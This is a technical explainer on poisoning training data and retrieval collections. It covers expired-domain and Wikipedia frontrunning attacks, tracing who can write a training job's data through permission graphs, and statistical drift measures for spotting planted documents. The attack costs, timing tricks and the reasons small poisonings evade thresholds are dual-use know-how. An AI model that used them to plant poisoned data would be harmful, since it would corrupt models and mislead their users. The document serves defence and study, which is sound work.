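The three datasets from 2023 appeared after the first version of the paper. For the other ten, the paper's text gives a buyable range of 0.02% to 0.79%, which differs slightly from its table. These shares are small, but at July 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of each dataset would have cost less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images.

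Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but a new dataset can be vulnerable as soon as it is released. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total to buy. Its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains collected early on to expire.

Buying expired domains lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people are still downloading it. To check whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for a year, answering each image request with an error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. Even with these strict conditions, they recorded more than 800 downloads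 that an attacker could have poisoned.

They then tested whether an attacker who controlled only the images could affect a model. They trained one CLIP model, which learns to match images with text, on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some images that an attacker could have bought control of. For each of ten target images, they used 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of the dataset, to make the model give the target a particular wrong label. This worked for 60% of the targets. For another ten targets, they tried to make a safety filter treat a harmless image as sexual or otherwise unsafe, which worked for 90%. These rates are rough because they come from only 20 targets and one trained model, but the results show that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions and that a tiny share of a very large dataset can be enough. Souly and colleagues later found that a tiny share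 can also be enough for language models.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed both their images and their owner. They found one in CC3M, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but about 4.2 million of that dataset's 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image by August 2022, and the researchers examined only a few thousand of them, so the search can't rule out a small attack. About 183 million images, 45% of the dataset, had changed within about nine months of its release, so a changed file on the open web is very weak evidence of an attack.

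### Frontrunning poisoning

Buying a domain gives an attacker lasting control over its content. Control over a Wikipedia article is usually brief, because volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. But a frontrunning edit only has to be in place when the snapshot process copies the article, and it stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later.

An attacker can time an edit to land just before a source is copied if the copying schedule is predictable. When Carlini and colleagues did their study, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process took nearly a day and followed a fixed order, so they could predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes in most cases.

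For ethical reasons they made no edits themselves. They estimated how quickly volunteers revert edits from 18 months of Wikipedia's history, ending in June 2022, and calculated

share of edits that survive = average over articles of (1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance of reversion before the copy).

They knew only a narrow interval for each article's copying time, so they used the end of the interval that made survival less likely. This gave 6.5% for English Wikipedia. Of 35 other language editions they tested, 22 were easier to poison. The median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%, mainly because smaller editions have more predictable copying times.

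Nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, because edit limits and bans would stop anyone editing that many articles. The figure also assumes the best timing, chosen with hindsight. But an attacker who cares about one subject needs to poison only a few articles, and at 6.5%, a single edit has roughly a one in fifteen chance of reaching the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues assumed only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts would improve the odds.

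The invented company's monthly export has the same weakness if customers can work out its date.

### Hashes, delays and what publishers have changed

Carlini and colleagues propose the same hash check against split-view poisoning as Vassilev and colleagues, in which download tools discard any image that doesn't match its recorded hash. The check stops the attack completely if the publisher recorded the hash before the attack. A developer can also use hashes to monitor later changes.

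A hash also rejects harmless changes. Websites resize images, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, all of which change the hash. The researchers measured the loss using an original copy of CC3M from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched, so a developer who enforced the hashes would have kept a third of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same after slight changes to an image, would keep more of it. But attackers can design an image to match a chosen perceptual hash, so it gives little protection against deliberate replacement.

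Wikipedia needs a different remedy, because anyone may change the articles at any time and there is no fixed original to compare them with. One proposal is to copy articles in random order, so an attacker has to keep an edit in place for much longer. Half of the reverted edits on English Wikipedia are undone within five minutes, but slow cases raise the mean to about 2.5 hours. With a random order over 24 hours, the protected share would be about 1 − 2.5/24, or just under 90%. The other proposal is to hold each snapshot for a time and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release. A one-day hold would catch about 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually revert.

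Both estimates assume that an attacker doesn't use extra accounts to restore the edit, and both methods work less well for articles that few people watch. The methods also rely on someone recognising the edit as malicious, which is the main difficulty in applying the idea to support tickets. The company could easily exclude tickets less than a week old from its export, but unlike Wikipedia it has no volunteers rereading them during that week.

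Neither remedy fits general web crawls such as Common Crawl well, because they have no trusted original version to hash and no moderators to catch bad edits. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control more sites. They leave the details to later work.

By the 2024 version of the paper, the publishers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION datasets in the table had released hashes of the images. The researchers also added hash checking to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. But users have to turn the check on, and LAION-400M's publishers made their hashes optional because many developers would rather keep the extra data. The three datasets from 2023 had no hashes. Publishing hashes also does little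 if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them.

The conference reviewers objected that the attack reveals no new flaw because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked this protection. The reviewers are right that hashing is an old technique, but someone deciding whether to trust a downloaded dataset needs to know whether the publisher and the download tool used it.

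These measurements are several years old. The share of expired domains in the older indexes has probably grown since 2022, but developers who check hashes are safe from replaced images. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION replaced its largest dataset, LAION-5B, which had about 5.85 billion image-text pairs, with a cleaned set of about 5.5 billion after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material. That revision dealt with illegal content, and the 2022 figures for expired domains can't be applied to the new index. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged Wikipedia's weakness before the original paper came out, but that doesn't mean it was fixed, so developers who train on snapshots should check how Wikimedia produces them now.

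### Grades of writability

A yes-or-no label would put the partner's uploads in the same class as an expired domain that any stranger can buy. A more useful scale considers who can write, how much they can write, whether review comes first and whether anyone records the change. Five grades cover most cases:

- Grade 0: nobody outside the trusted group can write.
- Grade 1: outsiders can propose changes, but a trusted reviewer approves each one before the pipeline copies it.
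- Grade 2: a known list of outsiders can write without prior review, and the company can see a record of who changed what.
- Grade 3: anyone, or anyone who opens an account, can write without prior review, and the company can see a record.
- Grade 4: outsiders can write without prior review, and the company can see no record of their changes.

The number of documents an outsider can write belongs beside the grade, as a count rather than a percentage. A low limit doesn't improve the grade, because one document can be enough to change an answer in retrieval. A low limit helps more in training, where Souly and colleagues' attack needed far more than one document. But a limit per account achieves little if one person can open many accounts.

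The table grades the invented company's four sources and two public ones. It assumes that only the documentation team belongs to the trusted group.

| Source | Who outside the group can write | How much | Review first? | Change recorded? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual pages | Nobody | None | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Staff wiki | Other employees | No set limit | No | Yes, in the page history | 2 |
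| Partner uploads | Named partner accounts | No set limit | No | Yes, in the write log | 2 |
| Resolved tickets | Any customer | No set limit | No, the agent answers the ticket but doesn't approve it as data | Yes, by customer account | 3 |
| Wikipedia snapshot | Almost anyone | Some, until edit limits or bans apply | No, most correction comes afterwards | Yes, in the public edit history | 3 |
| Image index without hashes | Each website's owner, or whoever buys an expired domain | Every listed image on the domain | No | No | 4 |

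If outsiders can write to a source by several routes, the source gets the grade of its worst route. A private bucket that accepts files from both a named partner and a public form is grade 3, or grade 4 if the form keeps no record of who sent each file. Requiring a reviewer to approve every file from both routes would lower the bucket to grade 1, although the reviewer could still miss a well-written falsehood.

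Each grade needs a date because a source's grade can change without any action by the company. Suppose the company also crawls a partner's website, and the partner shares a log of every edit. The site is grade 2 while the partner controls it. If the partner forgets to renew the domain and a stranger registers it, the site becomes grade 4, and the connector keeps copying from the same address.

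## Tracing a training job back to everyone who can write its data

To grade a source, a company has to know that the source feeds a training job and who can write to the source. Neither is obvious when the data pass through several scripts and buckets, but the company can work out both by drawing the pipeline as a graph and searching it backwards from the job.

### The backward search

The graph has nodes for jobs, datasets, storage, applications and identities, connected by four kinds of edge. A dataset is a file or table, and storage is the bucket or database that holds it, so anyone who can write to the storage can change the dataset. An identity is any account that can hold permissions. Some identities are roles, which are sets of permissions that a program or person takes on when needed.

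| Edge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reads from B | B's content enters A | The fine-tuning job reads from the monthly snapshot |
| A copies to B | A passes content on to B | The export script copies tickets to the snapshot bucket |
| A can write B | A can add, alter or delete content in B | The ticket application can write the ticket database |
| A can act as B | A can use B's permissions | An administrator can act as the export script's role |

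The search has four steps:

1. Start a set that contains only the training job.
2. Add every node that can influence a node already in the set. A can influence B if B reads from A, or if A copies to B, can write B or can act as B.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
4. List the identities in the set, and flag each one outside the trusted group, along with its path to the job.

The search visits each node once, so it takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into drawing the edges correctly, and applications need the most care. Customers don't appear in the ticket database's permissions, so whoever draws the graph has to add a "can write" edge from them to the ticket application. Anyone who can change a program's code or settings also needs a "can write" edge to that program, and the training code counts as an input to the job.

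For storage, the search must use effective write access, meaning what an identity can write to after all the rules are combined. A role's own policy might allow writing to a bucket while an organisation-wide rule forbids it. AWS offers an internal access analyzer that evaluates these policies together and lists every user and role in the organisation with access to a chosen bucket. It can supply many of the "can write" edges that lead to storage.

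A sensible rule is to limit the "can act as" edges to access that people already have. If the graph included every password that someone might steal, the search would flag everyone. A password saved in a shared file qualifies, because everyone who can open the file can already use the account.

### The ticket export

The trusted group for the invented company's monthly fine-tuning job needs to include more than the documentation team, because support agents write the replies that the model learns to imitate, and engineers run the pipeline. Suppose the company adds both. The search then goes as follows.

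| Step | Node | What can influence it | Anyone outside the trusted group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning job | The snapshot, the training code and the engineers who maintain that code | No |
| 2 | Snapshot bucket | The export script, through its own role | No |
| 3 | Export script | The ticket database, the customer ratings and the engineers who maintain the script | No |
| 4 | Ticket database and ratings | The ticket application, through its own account | No |
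| 5 | Ticket application | Support agents and every customer | Yes |

Customers write the input half of every training example, even though every storage permission here is correct. Only one role can write to the bucket, only one application can write to the database, and neither is open to the public. If an agent quotes a customer's suggested fix in the reply, the customer's words also enter the half that the model learns to produce. The search also finds that customers can influence which examples are exported, because the export script filters by their ratings.

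The company can't close the first path without giving up the tickets, which are the purpose of the export. It could close the second by no longer filtering on ratings. For the first, it can look for a node that every flagged path passes through, which here is the export script. Having a reviewer approve each ticket there would change the source from grade 3 to grade 1, and the reviewer would have about 2,200 tickets to read each month.

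The same search works for a retrieval collection if it starts from the sync job. For the support assistant's collection, it would also reach the partners and everyone who can edit the staff wiki.

### What existing checks test

Several cloud-security products already perform part of this search. Datadog's *Bedrock custom models should not train from publicly accessible s3 buckets* describes a rule for models that a company has customised on AWS's Bedrock service with data from S3, AWS's storage service. The main reason it gives is that outsiders could modify the data or inject malicious examples. But Datadog classes a bucket as public if everyone has any one of several rights, including the right to read, and no blocking setting overrides the grant. A bucket that the public can read but not write to therefore also fails the rule.

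A bucket that outsiders can read but not write is a smaller poisoning risk, but it can expose credentials that give them write access elsewhere. Nuth (2026), in *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, recounts an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed in November 2025. The attacker found AWS credentials in a public bucket that held data for a RAG system, and gained full administrator privileges in under ten minutes. The attacker then ran models at the victim's expense. Nuth mentions no poisoning, but the attacker could have used those privileges to rewrite any training data in the account.

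*Map AI-Driven Attack Paths in AWS and Azure*, from the security company Tenable, documents a query that finds identities with write access to buckets used as training input. The query does not check whether the public can read those buckets. A separate query looks for paths from the internet to AI services. The write-access query is the closest of these checks to the backward search, but as documented it traces back only to the identities. At the invented company, it would list the export script's role, which is supposed to have write access, and nothing in the result would point to the customers.

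Other checks separate reading from writing more clearly. AWS's *ACCT.08* says the company's Trusted Advisor tool gives a yellow finding when the public can list or read a bucket and a red one when the public can upload or delete. Trend Micro has a check for public writing alone, which looks for a write grant to everyone in a bucket's access control list, an older way of setting permissions. Trend Micro describes this grant as letting anyone add, delete or replace files, but AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview* says outsiders can add files but can't overwrite or delete those that belong to someone else. An added file is enough to poison a training job that reads everything in a folder, but a job that reads one named file wouldn't read it.

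AWS also has an external access analyzer, which reports access from outside a "zone of trust". The zone is the whole account or organisation. The ticket application's role is inside it, so the analyzer would not flag that role's access.

| Check | Public reading | Public writing | Writing by known identities | Outsiders' text that arrives through an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog's rule | Yes | Yes, under the same rule | No | No |
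| Tenable's write-access query | No | No | Yes | No |
| AWS Trusted Advisor | Yes, yellow | Yes, red | No | No |
| Trend Micro's check | No | Yes | No | No |
| AWS external access analyzer | Yes | Yes | Only those outside the zone of trust | No |
| AWS internal access analyzer | No | No | Yes, within the organisation | No |

Microsoft's Defender for Cloud also searches a graph, but in the opposite direction. According to Microsoft, the analysis starts at an entry point outside the organisation and follows the steps an attacker could take to reach an important target. Microsoft's *Identify attack paths and choke points* extends this to training and fine-tuning data, including data for models on Bedrock. Each path begins with an exploitable weakness, such as an exposed server or a leaked password. A forward search like this is good for deciding which weakness to fix first, but it would probably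 miss the ticket export, because a customer who opens a ticket doesn't exploit a weakness.

### How many training buckets are open

The usual figure for exposed training data comes from Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025*. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) quotes the relevant passages. Among organisations that had configured Bedrock training buckets, 14.3% had at least one without the Block Public Access setting. Among organisations that had configured Bedrock, 5% had at least one "overly-permissive" training bucket. Tenable's products collected the data between December 2022 and November 2024.

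In its press release, Tenable (2025) rounds the first figure to 14% and applies it to "organizations using Amazon Bedrock". This group is larger because a company can use Bedrock without training anything. Neither the press release nor AWSInsider's article gives the number of organisations, so a reader can't calculate a margin of error from them.

Tenable sells checks for this kind of exposure, and its *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* acknowledges that the research feeds into Tenable's product. This commercial interest doesn't make the count wrong, because the setting is either on or off. But the environments that Tenable's products scanned are not a random sample of Bedrock users. The phrase "at least one" also makes the problem sound more widespread than it may be. If each bucket had a 1% chance of lacking the setting, independently of the others, a company with 15 training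 buckets would have a 14% chance of having at least one bucket without it.

A bucket without Block Public Access can still be private. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* explains that new buckets are private by default and that the setting overrides any public access that someone grants later. Even a public bucket may allow strangers only to read. The 14% is therefore the share of organisations that lack a safeguard, and the share with a training bucket that strangers can write to is probably much smaller. The 5% figure may be closer to that share, but neither the press release nor AWSInsider defines "overly permissive".

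A partner named in the policy can still upload files with all the blocking options enabled, because AWS does not class a policy as public if it grants access only to a fixed list of accounts.

Even the newest data are almost two years old. Nuth, Tenable's head of product marketing for cloud, still cited the 14% in June 2026. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), which summarises the company's next annual report, has no newer figure for training buckets. It does include a measure of "can act as" edges, reporting that 18% of organisations had overly permissive roles that AWS's AI services could assume.

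### Paths that a bucket-by-bucket check misses

Mitiga's *Planting false realities in the AI training pipeline* describes an attack through an ordinary web application. Mitiga, a cloud-security company, presents it as a real incident that its staff investigated, with the customer's details anonymised and generalised. The customer's website let users upload documents for AI analysis. The application was supposed to save uploads in temporary storage, but its role could also write to a bucket that held training data. A flaw in how the application handled file names let the attacker replace a training dataset with an altered copy. The replacement automatically started a retraining job in SageMaker, AWS's service for building and training models. Once the new model was in use, the attacker could trigger chosen outputs with particular inputs.

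Mitiga names no victim and gives no date for the attack, so outsiders can't check the account. The model also appears to have been a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, so the case isn't evidence about language models. It is useful here because the attack path doesn't depend on the kind of model.

The bucket wasn't public, so a check for public access would have passed it, and an analyzer that treats everything inside the account as trusted would have ignored the role. Tenable's query should have listed the role, but someone would still have had to notice that it belonged to a public website. The backward search continues from the role to the application, and from there to anyone who can upload a file. The customer could have blocked that path by giving the application a role that could write only to temporary storage.

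The automatic retraining also left almost no time for an alarm. In Mitiga's account, the write itself started the training job, whereas the invented company has up to a month between a ticket's arrival and the export. If a write triggers training immediately, the company has to find the write path before anyone uses it.

Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attack scenarios that he and colleagues on IBM's X-Force Red team have performed in simulated attacks for clients. In one, they used a stolen access token to change code in a repository, and the training environment then fetched and ran that code. In another, they found a password in a data scientist's notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) and used it to enter a server that tracked the company's models. Other scenarios relied on cloud credentials with broad permissions.

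None of the seven scenarios involved poisoning training data, though two involved altering stored model files to run an attacker's commands when loaded. The paths still matter for data because, as Hawkins notes, machines in a training environment often hold credentials for other systems, including a company's main data stores. In the graph, the job reads from the code repository, so everyone who can change the code has a path to the job. Everyone who can read the notebook can act as the account whose password it contains. Someone who reviewed only the training bucket's settings would miss both paths.

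Some of these edges come from defaults that nobody at the company chose. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reports that the default roles in several AWS services, including SageMaker, granted overly broad permissions, such as full access to S3. Since the permission is attached to the role, it doesn't appear in the bucket's policy.

A service can use a bucket that belongs to someone else. Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* describes flaws, discovered in February 2024, in six AWS services that created buckets automatically. An outsider could create a bucket before the service did. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Amazon fixed the flaws between March and June 2024. A scan of a customer's own buckets would have missed a bucket owned by an outsider, so the graph should record the owner of every storage node.

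### Where the search can fail

The search finds only the paths that someone has recorded, and no permission system lists all the ways an application accepts text. The ticket application might also turn incoming emails into tickets, or import messages from a chat service. Staff can test for such paths by opening a ticket from an ordinary customer account, including a harmless and unique phrase, and checking whether the phrase appears in the next snapshot. If it does, the path exists, and the engineers can remove the test ticket before training begins. If it doesn't, they know only that one ticket didn't get through on that occasion.

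Undocumented copies are harder to find. Suppose an engineer once copied old tickets into a shared folder, and the export script still reads them from there. The graph will show the folder but may show nothing leading into it. The company should treat any dataset without a known origin as externally writable until someone explains where it came from. Palo Alto Networks' *The AI Blind Spot in AWS S3 Vectors* (2026) describes a similar problem in retrieval, where development teams can quickly create search indexes across many accounts without the security team knowing. Palo Alto Networks has a reason to stress the problem, since it sells a product that discovers such indexes and traces their data to the source, but it is right that assessing each bucket or index separately makes it hard to see how data move between them.

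The search cannot go past a partner's boundary, so the graph shows each partner as a single outside node, no matter how many people there can write the data. Outside companies may also have permissions in the company's own cloud. In its 2026 summary, Tenable reports that 53% of organisations had given third parties accounts that could take on highly risky permissions. Those accounts belong in the graph as separate identities, each with its own "can act as" edges.

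The graph can also be out of date. AWS warns that its external analyzer may take up to 30 minutes to reflect a changed policy, and its internal analyzer several minutes or hours. A change to the account-level setting that blocks public access may take up to six hours to appear. These delays matter little for a monthly export if permissions rarely change, but they matter a great deal if someone gains write access for an hour, alters a file and then removes the permission. A tool that checked permissions only once a day, at a time unrelated to the attack, would have a one in 24 chance of detecting that access.

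Running the search just before the job doesn't solve this, since an altered file remains after the person who changed it loses permission. The search needs to cover everyone who could write to the data at any time between its arrival and the moment the company froze the snapshot. The company can reconstruct that group from the history of permission changes, if its cloud provider keeps one, by running the search on every version of the graph from that period. The result is a list of people who could have changed the data. To find out whether any of them did, the company needs a record of the writes.

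## Measuring a sudden change in a collection's composition

The invented company's permission graph shows that partners can write to the support collection, but not that one of them uploaded 2,000 extra files last week. To notice the upload, the company has to compare the collection with an earlier version.

The company could run this comparison on the whole collection, the latest additions, or the documents that searches pass to the language model. The 2,000 files make up two thirds of the week's additions but barely change the whole collection, and they never reach a prompt if nobody asks about their subject. Five tickets aimed at one popular question would stand out only in the search results.

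### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the customers on whom they built a scoring model. It has become close to an industry standard in credit scoring, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The same formula works for documents sorted into categories:

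PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a category grows and negative when it shrinks, so no term is below zero. Changes in different categories therefore can't cancel each other out, and the largest terms come from the categories most responsible for the change.

Suppose the 2,000 extra partner files arrive in an otherwise normal week, bringing its additions to 3,000. The table compares that week's additions with a normal week's.

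| Source | Normal week | This week | Difference in share | ln(new ÷ old) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual pages | 30% | 10.0% | −0.200 | −1.099 | 0.220 |
| Resolved tickets | 55% | 18.3% | −0.367 | −1.099 | 0.403 |
| Staff wiki | 10% | 3.3% | −0.067 | −1.099 | 0.073 |
| Partner uploads | 5% | 68.3% | +0.633 | 2.615 | 1.656 |
| PSI | | | | | 2.35 |

Credit analysts commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change, so 2.35 would trigger an alert at either threshold. But if the company calculates PSI for the whole collection, the same upload raises the partner share only from 5% to 6.8%, and the PSI is about 0.006, which counts as stable.

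With five extra partner files instead of 2,000, PSI is about 0.0005 even for the week's additions.

Ordinary growth hides the attack in the whole-collection PSI, since 12 or 13 weeks of normal additions would change the composition as much as the 2,000 files did. After a year of normal additions and no attack, that PSI would be about 0.055, nine times the figure for the attack.

### Choosing categories

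Sorting by source alone can hide a change within a source. Suppose ten partners normally upload five files each per week. If one account uploads all 50 and the other nine upload nothing, partner uploads are still 5% of the additions, and PSI by source is zero. Sorting by account would reveal the change. But with only five files per account, one partner's holiday or product launch also changes the shares a lot. The company could run both versions and set a higher threshold for the account version.

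Some categories are also easier for an attacker to control. Whoever uploads a file chooses its topic, its format and often the author's name in its properties. The company's own systems record which account uploaded the file and when it arrived, so those details are harder to fake.

Shares and counts both have to be monitored because either can change while the other stays the same. If 2,000 extra documents arrive in the usual proportions, PSI for the additions stays at zero while the count triples. *RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a login service has a normal number of failed sign-ins but one source has grown from 2% of them to 30%.

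Ahmed's method compares each window's shares with those of a harmless reference period, using a score closely related to PSI. He tested it on three sets of computer system logs. In one test he kept the number of events fixed and changed only how common rare categories were, so monitoring event counts could not reveal the change. His method scored 0.787 and a neural network scored 0.771, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of normal and abnormal windows. The method can detect some changes in shares that event counts miss, but it still confuses many normal and abnormal windows. Ahmed did not test it on document collections.

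### Choosing a baseline

The baseline for a week's additions should be earlier additions rather than the whole collection. Tickets are 25% of the collection but 55% of normal additions, so comparing a normal week with the whole collection would give a PSI of about 0.44. The alarm would go off every week, and the staff would soon ignore it.

That baseline can be fixed or rolling. A fixed reference period goes out of date as the business changes. A rolling one, such as the average of the previous 12 weeks, stays current, but it also comes to include any attack that nobody notices. If a hijacked partner account uploads 50 extra files every week, those extra files count as normal after 12 weeks. Keeping one older snapshot as a second baseline reduces this problem, but a comparison with it won't reveal poison that was already there when the company took the snapshot.

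Ordinary changes to a collection can suddenly make its baseline unsuitable. *RAGOps* (2025), a paper on running retrieval systems, notes that connecting a source from a new subject area shifts the distribution of the data, and that slower shifts also happen over time. After connecting a source, the company should check it and then start a new baseline. The check should come first because the reset removes the evidence of a sudden change.

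### Choosing a window

The window is the period over which the company groups additions together. Suppose a normal working day brings 200 documents in the usual proportions, and on one working day 200 extra partner files also arrive.

| Window | Normal additions | Additions with the extra files | PSI | PSI that chance alone exceeds in about 5% of normal windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 200 | 400 | 1.45 | 0.04 |
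| One week | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Four weeks | 4,000 | 4,200 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the daily and weekly alarms go off and the four-weekly one does not. A shorter window detects a burst better and sooner, but its measurements vary more by chance because it contains fewer documents.

A slow trickle is a different problem, since no single window contains much of it. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week. Suppose the company expects 50 partner files a week and allows for 4 more:

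this week's score = the larger of 0 and (last week's score + this week's uploads − 54)

If someone adds 20 extra files every week, the score rises by about 16 a week, so an alarm set at 35 would go off in the third week. A simple weekly limit would probably miss the extra files, because 70 uploads is within three standard deviations of the usual 50 if uploads arrive independently.

### Setting the threshold

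The PSI thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 are conventions from credit scoring. They don't adjust for the number of documents in the window or the number of categories, both of which affect how high PSI goes by chance. In the table above, a PSI of 0.03 over four weeks is far below 0.1 but about 15 times the level PSI would rarely exceed by chance.

du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to find that level by simulation. The company draws 1,000 imaginary documents at random according to the normal shares, calculates PSI, and repeats this many times. The value that only 5% of the runs exceed becomes the threshold, which is about 0.008 for four categories. A week with five extra partner files, at 0.0005, is well within ordinary variation.

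*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets its alarms in a similar way, choosing every alarm level by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a real shift raise an alarm. It monitors language models that make decisions, using CUSUM and tests on windows, one of which covers 50 decisions.

Simulated thresholds assume that documents arrive independently, but a network outage can produce a hundred tickets in an afternoon, so real weeks vary more than simulated ones. With a very large sample, almost any difference exceeds the threshold. For 100,000 documents, the simulated threshold would be about 0.00008, which the whole collection would exceed after two normal weeks. Du Pisanie and colleagues report that researchers have widely criticised both rules of thumb and significance tests, and see some merit in each.

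The company's own history is probably a better guide. The company can calculate PSI for every week of the past year, investigate the highest values, and set the threshold just above those with an innocent explanation. A year has only 52 weeks, so this can't establish a false positive rate as low as 1%, but the history includes the outages and product launches that a simulation leaves out.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

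PSI becomes infinite when a category is new, because the formula divides by the category's old share, which is zero. This would happen if the company connected a customer forum and one post arrived in the first week. Analysts often replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on which number they pick. If the post is one of 1,001 additions, replacing the zero with 0.01% adds about 0.002 to PSI, and replacing it with 0.0001% adds about 0.007.

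The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each set of shares with their average. Let P be the old shares, Q the new shares, and M = (P + Q) ÷ 2. Then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

Each sum runs over the categories, and a category with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no category in common.

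For the 2,000 partner files, the divergence is about 0.35 for the week's additions and 0.001 for the whole collection. With five extra files, it is about 0.00008 for the additions. When changes are small, the divergence is always roughly 0.18 times PSI, so switching from one to the other does not make a small attack easier to find. Unlike PSI, the divergence stays finite and has a fixed upper limit. The company can detect a new source without statistics, by raising an alert whenever a document arrives from a source it has never seen.

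Both measures use only the category labels, so they can't detect edits in place or distinguish 50 partner files with good instructions from 50 with bad ones.

### Measuring a change in the embeddings

Embeddings let the company look for changes in meaning without choosing categories first. The simplest measure is the centroid shift. The centroid is the average of all the vectors in a set, and the shift is the distance between the old centroid and the new one:

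centroid = (sum of the vectors) ÷ (number of vectors)

centroid shift = ‖new centroid − old centroid‖

When documents arrive and none leave, the centroid of the collection moves by a simple fraction of the distance to the newcomers:

shift = (added documents ÷ total after adding) × distance from the old centroid to the centroid of the added documents

The 2,000 partner files would move the whole collection's centroid about 2% of the way to their own centroid. They make up two thirds of the week's additions, so they would move the centroid of those additions about 67% of the way from a normal week's centroid to their own. As before, the shift is larger in the weekly window because the files are a larger share of the documents. Five files among 1,005 additions would move the week's centroid 0.5% of the way to their own.

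Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the centroid. If half of the new documents lie on one side of the old centroid and half lie equally far away on the other, the centroid does not move. A collection could split into two new subjects, or its documents could become much more varied, with almost no shift in the centroid.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distributions instead of their averages. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. A common choice is

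k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number σ sets how quickly it falls. Then:

MMD² = average k between pairs of old documents + average k between pairs of new documents − 2 × average k between an old document and a new one

If the old and new documents come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. If the new documents form a separate group, they resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones, and MMD² rises. With this kernel and enough data, any difference between the two distributions produces a positive value, including balanced changes that don't move the centroid.

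With limited data, chance differences between samples can hide a few poisoned documents. When a fraction ε of the new documents comes from an attacker and the rest are normal, MMD² is ε² times what it would be if all of them came from the attacker. For five attacker documents among 1,005, ε² is about 1 in 40,000. MMD² can't exceed 2 with this kernel, so those five can contribute at most 0.00005. With samples of about 1,000 documents, chance differences can be around 0.001, or 20 times as large.

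The result also depends on σ. If σ is very large, MMD measures little more than the centroid shift, and if it is very small, every document looks unrelated to every other. Comparing all pairs is slow for a large collection, so the company would usually compare random samples, which are likely to leave out a handful of planted documents.

Neither embedding measure detects a small factual change, such as the altered voltage in the partner's installation guide. Both shift sharply when the embedding model changes, because the old and new vectors are not comparable. *RAGOps* lists replacing the embedding method among the changes that should prompt new tests. The company should record which model produced each vector and compare only vectors from the same model.

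### Measuring what searches return

The composition of the documents that reach the language model needs to be measured separately from that of the whole collection. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes attacks in which several planted passages support the same false claim in different words. In its Natural Questions experiment, at least one planted passage reached the language model in 94.1% of the targeted trials, and planted passages were a majority of the five retrieved in 52.9%. The damage to answers followed the number of planted passages retrieved more closely than their share of the collection, which can be negligible.

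A company that logs the identifiers of retrieved chunks can calculate their composition by source, account and age. Whether it notices an attack can depend on how it groups the questions. Suppose the support assistant answers 10,000 questions a week with five chunks each, and an attacker's five tickets fill the results for one question that customers ask 20 times a week. The tickets make up 100 of the 50,000 retrieved chunks, or 0.2%, which is too little to notice. If the company measures each group of similar questions separately, the tickets make up every chunk retrieved for one group. Checks for hub documents use the same log but look for a single document retrieved for many unrelated questions.

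Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose that operators track the index version, the time of each refresh and the reputation of each source. They recommend an immediate alert for abrupt shifts, such as 80% of the retrieved context coming from new or unverified sources. In one of their examples, a faulty data pipeline refreshes a legal assistant's index with outdated case law, without any attack. The assistant starts citing superseded decisions, and nobody notices because there are no version numbers or timestamps.

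They also recommend logging the changes in each index update and checking them for spikes in additions or removals, shifts in the embeddings, and near-duplicates from a small number of sources. Another proposal is to watch for large changes in the top search results after an update. The invented company could do this by running a few hundred standard questions before and after each sync and comparing the top five chunks. This would take little compute and would detect edits and deletions as well as additions, but only on subjects the questions cover.

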